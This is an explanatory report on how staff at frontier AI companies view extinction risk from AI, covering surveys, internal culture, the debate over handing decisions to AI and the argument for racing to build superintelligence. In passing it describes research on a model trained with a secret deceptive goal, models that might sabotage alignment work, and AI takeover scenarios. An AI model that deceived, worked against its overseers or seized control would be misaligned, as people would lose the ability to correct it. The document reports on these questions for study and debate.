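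Anthropic credits its culture for its low staff turnover. In its stock market filing, it reported "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the year to September 2026, a figure that counts only departures of people it wanted to keep. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, a higher share than any of its competitors. But employees whose shares are rising sharply have a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they believe.

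### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Departures can leave a company with fewer researchers who worry about AI risk. OpenAI lost a group of them when Anthropic's founders left, and then built up another. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to remove Sam Altman that November, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

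Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic within weeks. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic who had also left OpenAI over safety, estimated that about half of its roughly 30 staff working on long-term AGI safety had gone. OpenAI had clearly lost the leaders of that work. In October, The Verge Today (2024) described Anthropic as still poaching OpenAI's safety researchers.

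Moves like these make the companies more different even if nobody changes their mind. Each worried researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic leaves fewer people at OpenAI to object to a risky decision. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was about eleven to one. SignalFire did not establish how many engineers moved because of safety concerns.

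OpenAI's leaders still expressed alarm. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" for anyone who had grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His remark is consistent with Coxon's complaint that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, if senior researchers are very worried and others at the company are less so.

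The movements have weaker ties to Google DeepMind and Meta, and much less is publicly known about how staff there form their beliefs. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) relays an Axios report that extinction had become a familiar subject of argument among staff at Google, OpenAI and Meta. This suggests that the belief was common at those companies but far from universal, since people do not argue much about something they all take for granted.

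Meta's most prominent scientist, Yann LeCun, spent years arguing against these beliefs. In November 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Anthropic of scaring people to influence regulation, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. A year later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, as Nash reported in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*. These statements show that Meta's leadership has changed its tone, but they are poor evidence of what its engineers think.

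### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Wang wrote during an argument about whether people should want to keep control at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not estimate how many employees agree.

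Supporters of handing control to AI reason from cases like self-driving cars. If AI drives more safely than people do, more people die if we insist on human drivers. They think the same would apply to curing diseases or preventing disasters, so refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical once AI is reliably better at these things. This reasoning depends on the AI having good goals, so an employee could favour an eventual handover and also believe that a superintelligence built with present methods might kill everyone.

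Mills also cited a company slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei had told The New York Times in February that people would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, but he has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that he does not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that autocrats' defenders have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI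 drive cars or design drugs, which he supports in many cases. He also wants limits on AI building its own successors, because it might improve faster than people can control.

Axios stood by its story and told Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Axios repeated in a follow-up that people familiar with the company's discussions call the belief common (reposted by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026).

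Amodei's denial and Axios's report can both be true. He denied holding the view himself, and his remarks about life-critical decisions fit the distinction he draws between governing society and doing particular jobs. Neither he nor the company's spokesperson said what Anthropic's employees believe. The spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios's headline, about "surrendering human free will", went well beyond the reported belief, which concerned some decision-making power.

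Not everyone who expects a handover to AI wants one. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, asks readers to imagine a firm whose AI does nearly everything better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Human managers only slow the firm down, so its owners stop intervening, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. People would lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. Ball thinks many people in technology expect something like this but rarely say so. He told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who hold it think the outcome would be good. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, but Ball's point applies equally to both companies.

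### Whether "cult" is the right word

An Anthropic hiring manager texted a candidate who had failed the culture interview that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot that Tiku saw. An investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

Anthropic reportedly screens newcomers for their values and tells them they are helping to safeguard humanity. Its leader is said to speak to employees about the future twice a month. Employees reportedly call themselves "Ants" and have their own name for his talks. One former employee described a pervasive feeling that because Anthropic acts responsibly, gaining more power is also responsible. That reasoning is worrying in any organisation because it treats every gain in power as good.

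Many employers have a mission, private jokes and a demanding interview, but few people call them cults. The word usually implies that members give up their own judgment, lose contact with outsiders and find it very hard to leave. Anthropic recruits salespeople and experienced executives from ordinary technology companies, and its employees can take their skills to a competitor. Coxon resigned publicly and later addressed a protest outside its headquarters. According to Znews, Anthropic dismissed someone it had identified as the source of a leak about Amodei's views on Middle Eastern investment, but many companies would have done the same, so such secrecy is weak evidence of a cult.

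Current Anthropic employees also criticise the company in public. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger backed him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). A cult would probably not let a senior member say publicly that it did not know how to achieve its central purpose.

Groupthink is a more plausible charge. Hubinger and Marks contradicted any impression that the danger was under control, but they did not question the belief that the danger is real. Stronger evidence against groupthink would be a senior employee who said publicly that the risk of extinction was negligible and still got promoted. Vendrov's teammate came closest, but only at lunch in an office of about forty people.

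## What company staff believe, as far as it has been measured

Nobody has published a representative poll of the staff of a frontier AI company. Such a poll would need anonymous answers from most of a random sample of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. Without one, people who describe what AI developers believe are generalising from the colleagues they know.

Insiders make confident claims about what their colleagues believe. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private, according to TheWrap (2026). Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, agreed with him but spoke only of "many researchers", as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. "Many" could mean 5% of a company or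 60%. Existing surveys cover safety researchers or published AI researchers in general, and company staff are only part of each group.

### Safety researchers in 2021

The closest thing to a survey of company staff is five years old. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). They included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI.

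He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (38%) answered. Their average answer was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Nobody gave DeepMind as their employer, and 17 people named no employer.

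The 73 people who did not answer could change this picture a great deal. Suppose that they were much less worried and would have averaged 5% on the first question. The average for the whole group would then be

(44 × 30% + 73 × 5%) / 117 ≈ 14%

which is less than half the published figure. The 5% is only an assumption. If the 73 were more worried than those who replied, and would have averaged 40%, the group average would be 36%. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded, and nothing in the results shows in which direction.

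In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would put the chance of roughly the outcome in his first question above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 (58%) did. Opinion may have shifted in four years, but Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on his claim. He knew the field well and had still probably overestimated how worried his colleagues were, so Coxon could have made the same mistake about his own colleagues. Bensinger also noticed that people with high estimates left many more comments. If they also talk more at work, a company's staff will seem more worried than they are.

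### Published AI researchers

The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, which has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of the about 20,000 authors invited in October 2023 took part. About half of the participants (1,321) gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

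AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time the median was 10% and the mean 18%. The most detailed press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

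Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of these respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many of them must therefore see a serious chance of disaster without wanting to slow down. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers different questions. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

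The AI Impacts survey team said that its surveys probably under-represented researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. The missing researchers could be more worried than academics because they see unreleased models, or less worried because they chose to build them.

### What critics say about these surveys

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that a machine better than humans at every task will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took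 part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to the question behind the 5% figure, which refers only to "future AI advances". But his refusal shows how a survey can be skewed when sceptics decline because they dislike the questions, leaving an average of the people who remain. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. That would put off worried and unworried researchers alike. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a sample full of junior people would understate that concern.

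A reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts had checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Such checks can compare people by country or career stage, for example, but not by how worried they are, which is unknown for people who didn't respond. If the nine in ten who did not reply to the 2024 survey would have averaged 5%, the true mean was about 6% instead of 18%.

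Scientific American also reported that some researchers suspected that funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds had influenced AI Impacts' survey questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think. She also argued that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers see an existential risk.

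Her reply cannot rule out an unconscious slant, but the human survey data are public, so critics can analyse them themselves. AI Impacts also kept almost all its questions the same from 2016 to 2023, as its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. A slanted question should push up the answers every year, so it can't easily explain why the median stayed at 5% in 2022 and 2023 and then doubled.

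Answers still depend on how a survey raises the subject. Portfolio describes a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. Many researchers who give a 10% chance of catastrophe when asked for a number apparently don't think about it much.

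### How engineers see the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey about the reasons behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 18 (about 16%) worked in industry, though not necessarily at a frontier company.

According to the abstract, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's table has 77%), while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The table's 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a person can think that a danger deserves researchers' attention and that other people exaggerate it.

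Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The gap between academics and people in industry is too small to mean much, because one of those groups had only 18 people. The gap between safety researchers and the rest is much larger, but only about ten safety researchers answered, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. If frontier companies are at all similar, a survey of their safety teams would badly overstate how worried the rest of the staff are.

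Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and knew more AI safety vocabulary. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. This cannot be right as worded, because in the paper's table 37% knew at least a little about the idea, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. By either figure, most of these experts did not know one of the main steps in the argument for catastrophe.

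### What a stated probability means

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction above 10%. This number describes how strongly he believes it will happen, and he could not have calculated it from past cases because there are no similar ones.

People have good reason to trust a weather forecaster's probabilities if it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gives a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can have a similar record for predicting human extinction. Someone who has forecast elections well has shown skill at estimating probabilities, but may have none at judging superintelligence.

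The answers also depend on what exactly the question covers, and the main surveys asked about different outcomes.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 (second question) | The future is drastically less valuable because AI did not do what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16% |
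| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | None | 10% | 18% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Bensinger's question also covered futures that were much better than the present but fell far short of what they could have been. One respondent answered 50% but explained that his or her answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Answers to the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders ranged from 5% to 95%. One person in that survey put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

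The word "catastrophe" can cover events much smaller than human extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years if AI developers and governments carried on as usual.

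The means in the table are higher than the medians because a few people give very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%. Neither number means that the group agrees on the risk. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5%, but some researchers thought the danger was zero and others thought it more likely than not.

A popular number can also spread by repetition. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating published estimates. People who read the same forums and eat lunch together can also repeat each other's estimates, so twenty colleagues who all say 10% may have made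 far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

Even a rough estimate is informative. Someone who puts the danger at 10% is claiming that it is far too large to ignore, and could not honestly give the same number for an asteroid strike this decade. But the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% is not meaningful.

### What individuals inside the companies say

In a 2022 memo to staff, long before extinction became front-page news, Dario Amodei reportedly put the chance that AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20% to 30%. His later public figure of 25% falls in the middle of that range, although it covers the vaguer outcome of things going "really, really badly". NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives his public range as 10% to 25%. Amodei therefore told employees much the same as he later told the public, which is good evidence that he did not invent the danger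 for journalists, although a chief executive also has reason to impress staff.

Marks's remark that senior employees are generally more worried may be more informative, because it describes a pattern across many people. But it is one person's impression, and he leads a safety team. If he is right, Amodei and the other leaders who speak in public are more worried than their average employee, so their estimates are a poor guide to what a typical engineer thinks. If Coxon is also right that executives tone down their fears for the press, the gap is even wider.

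In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit the sample is unrepresentative, because they approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic.

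These interviews show that well-informed people at several companies sincerely hold the belief and will defend it on camera. Even many more interviews would not reveal how many of their colleagues disagree, because an engineer who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to give an interview about it.

### How far the movements explain the belief

An employee may have feared superintelligence before applying for the job, learned to fear it from colleagues or LessWrong, or become afraid because of what the models can do. The survey answer would be the same in each case, so the surveys cannot directly show how much effective altruists and rationalists influenced employees' beliefs.

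The idea is older than both movements. Turing and Good had each raised it by 1959. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, warned about machines that people cannot easily interrupt. He thought their makers needed to be sure that the machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. Developers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener reached it by thinking about automation, forty years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute.

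Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known recent examples. Both helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and neither has a background in effective altruism or LessWrong. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and said that progress in language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might overtake people. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he has since told the BBC that 10% seems a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

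Their alarm is not completely independent of the movements, however. By 2023, anyone who became worried about AI could find a ready-made set of arguments in Bostrom's book and on the forums. The worried scientists also now work with people from the movements. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and a researcher at Forethought, an institute with roots in effective altruism. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI without joining either movement, but they might have thought differently if the movements had never existed.

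Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy in its early days, so by 2026 he had known the arguments about AI risk for about a decade, and they had not changed much since 2016. For much of that time he expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he wrote that recent progress in AI had led him to see a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

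The AI Impacts surveys suggest that something similar happened more widely. In 2022 the typical respondent expected an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the December 2024 survey the date was 2042. Over the same period the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster doubled. The surveys can't show how much of this rise came from the rapid improvement of chatbots and how much from the movements' influence. Most of these researchers never attended an effective altruist conference, but they had read two years of headlines about AI risk, many of which drew on the movements' arguments.

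Experience with the models cannot be the whole explanation, because people with similar experience disagree. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger during his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 533 people at Anthropic but only 62 at Meta, a far larger company, had signed the staff letter on slowing AI by July 28, 2026. Meta's engineers also use powerful models every day, though they may not have seen the same ones. Signatures depend on people's willingness to sign and on colleagues recruiting one another, as well as on belief, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without differences in hiring and company culture.

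Hiring probably does most to explain worry about AI among staff on safety teams and at Anthropic, which drew its early employees mainly from the AI safety community and still asks candidates about the dangers of AI. The movements clearly contributed by bringing together people who shared this worry and giving them somewhere to work. This explains why Anthropic's staff as a whole are so worried, but not why individual employees became worried.

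In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by teaching the basic concepts, but the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The survey also suggests that many people become concerned without the movements' theory, either for other reasons or because of a much simpler version of the argument. At least 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 40% must fall into both groups.

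Even people who know the arguments about AI risk well accept different versions of them. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews from 2023 and early 2024 with 17 AI safety experts, all of whom took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, but two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual decay of human institutions. Several named insularity or a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. This much disagreement suggests that the movements do not simply pass on a doctrine.

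The movements probably had a larger effect on how much weight people give to the danger than on how likely they think it is. Half of the published researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, yet in the study of 4,000 researchers only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Among effective altruists, a 10% chance of human extinction can be enough to determine someone's choice of career, and the movement's fellowships help people who make that choice find jobs. A university researcher who has had no contact with effective altruists may give the same probability and continue to work on image recognition.

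## Why people who fear superintelligence build it

Anthropic's leaders treat the danger that AI could kill everyone as a reason to help build superintelligence. The Week quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who thinks Dario Amodei is convinced both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do.

The case for building has four premises:

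1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one company does.
2. The world is safer if a careful developer is at the frontier.
3. A company needs commercial success to influence laws and the industry's habits.
4. If worried people leave, or a worried company stops, nothing changes except who does the work.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as flatly asserting the first premise, that others will go ahead regardless. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies made the milder claim that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. Mowshowitz quotes the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

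The second premise is partly about research. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger plan a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). His team wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. A result from a weak model may not hold for a strong one, so Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the most advanced models. A company can be sure of having those models only if it builds them.

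On the third premise, Amodei told Big Technology in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he hoped Anthropic's growing weight would help him influence the industry. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that efforts to raise standards are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, defends a version of the fourth premise. He opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best and that people should work toward one, but he expects that effort to fail. Humanity would then need some of the leading companies to care about alignment, and they would care less if every employee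 who cares about it had resigned.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest account of this reasoning in a post in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Much of the post reads like an argument against Anthropic. He put the chance that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

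He also thought nobody had an adequate plan. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI solve the problem. The second would require models weaker than superintelligence to make enormous progress in alignment research very quickly, while people struggled to check their work and some of the models might be working against them. He thought the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence did not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it was the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways".

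Carlsmith joined because he judged, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the strongest models, share its alignment research, set an example and argue for regulation with an insider's authority. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, but he was wary of relying on it to do them when that would cost a lot of money. He also thought one person's work could be worth doing even at a company that did more harm than good.

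Carlsmith accepted several drawbacks in joining Anthropic. His move added to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, which could encourage groupthink. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there, though not to write about AI in general. He might also absorb his colleagues' opinions, or hesitate to hurt a company whose shares he owned, so he planned to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave. Declining the shares would have been a simpler precaution, and a LessWrong reader of his post asked why he would take any when his job might require him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

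On the EA Forum, another reader said the post fully justified not working at Anthropic, even though the person who wrote it had concluded the opposite. The reader counted 16 people who disagreed with this comment and three who agreed.

### Why so much depends on inevitability

Carlsmith himself says that the case for building superintelligence fails without the first premise. If nobody else were going to build it, Anthropic would be creating the danger it wants to reduce.

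Believing that the race is unstoppable can also help make it unstoppable. If five companies would each stop if the other four did, but each is sure the others won't, all five will carry on, and each can point to the rest as proof that it was right. Carlsmith considered this problem and replied that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic could not change their minds by setting an example.

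That may be true of some companies, but others have shown interest in a deal. By March 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed in principle to stop AI research if every other company did, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, said that some people who build AI feel helpless and want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They believe that one company cannot end the race. Governments might still be able to, and Carlsmith himself supports enforceable limits that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to make it safe.

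In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he is confident that anyone who makes this choice must do everything possible to change the circumstances that forced it.

### A small model of the bet

A model with invented numbers shows what the argument needs. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company doesn't exist. If it does exist, there is an even chance that it leads the race, which brings the risk down to 10%, and an even chance that a rival leads, which leaves it at 20%. The overall risk is

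0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

so the company has made the world safer by five percentage points. But another strong competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If the extra competition adds six points whoever leads, the risk becomes

0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 26% = 21%

and the benefit is gone. More generally, the company lowers the risk only if

chance that it leads × (rival's risk − its own risk) > risk added by competition

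Rivals might also copy the company's safety practices. If this lowered their risk by three percentage points, the total would fall from 21% to 19.5%, just below the original 20%. Anthropic's case can therefore hold even with a good deal of extra competition, if the company changes how others behave.

In the model so far, somebody always builds superintelligence. Suppose instead that, without the careful company, there would be a one-in-three chance of governments stopping everyone, and that the company's success removes this chance by making the race look respectable. The risk without the company is then two thirds of 20%, or about 13%. This is lower than the 15% risk with the company, so the company does harm even if competition adds no risk.

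Benchmarks show roughly which company is ahead, but nobody can measure how risky each company would be as the leader, how much danger competition adds or how likely a halt would have been. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic either. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines one, but he notes that you also have to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be making OpenAI safer and others speeding up its work. People who work on AI risk already disagree widely about the overall danger, so they are unlikely to agree about a difference of five or six points.

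### Objections from people who share the fear

The argument has already added companies to the race. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI and later Anthropic both exist partly because their founders distrusted the leading company. This probably sped up the race considerably. Most staff must also be wrong if those at every company think their own is the most careful.

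The commentator Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic also makes the race look acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which he argued that if people so worried about AI are building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

Alexander's fallback plan is for the good companies to get as far ahead as they can, then use that lead to work on safety and release their AI at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that this plan differs in tone from open calls for American dominance but amounts to basically the same thing. Both sides say that they are the good guys and must therefore accelerate. The plans would differ in practice, however, if the careful company did stop racing and use its lead to work on safety.

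Whether it could do so depends on how long its lead is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other developers. CA23 thinks the lead will probably be less than a month. In the small model, a lead that short might leave the careful company's risk at 18% instead of 10%. The company would then lower the overall risk by only one percentage point, before accounting for any extra competition.

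Alexander is far more hopeful. He gives a really good version of his fallback plan a better than 90% chance of working, although his overall p(doom) is 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead less than a sixth as long.

Other critics argue that stopping does change something. When Coxon resigned, Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). One employee's departure therefore appears to have had an effect. But a twentieth resignation would probably get less attention, and Coxon can no longer influence Anthropic's research from inside.

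A company could also stop temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that OpenAI or Anthropic halt its research on more capable models and move those staff to alignment and products. If no rival followed, it would resume the research. The company would lose some of its lead but would find out whether others were willing to stop. Irving admits that the evidence about rivals' intentions would be ambiguous, and that companies are bad at judging such evidence.

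The argument for building superintelligence also benefits the people who make it. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week, so an argument for staying there deserves extra suspicion. Their wealth does not prove the argument's premises false, and Carlsmith was writing about the danger years before Anthropic paid him. A company can better guard against motivated reasoning by saying in advance what would make it stop, as Anthropic once did.

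### The promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from Tech Trenches, calls this the one commitment that bound the company.

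Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, it turned some of the company's unilateral commitments into industry-wide recommendations. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models should give a "strong argument" that they are not making catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but does not commit to following all of them unilaterally. It still commits to some safeguards, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models.

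Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

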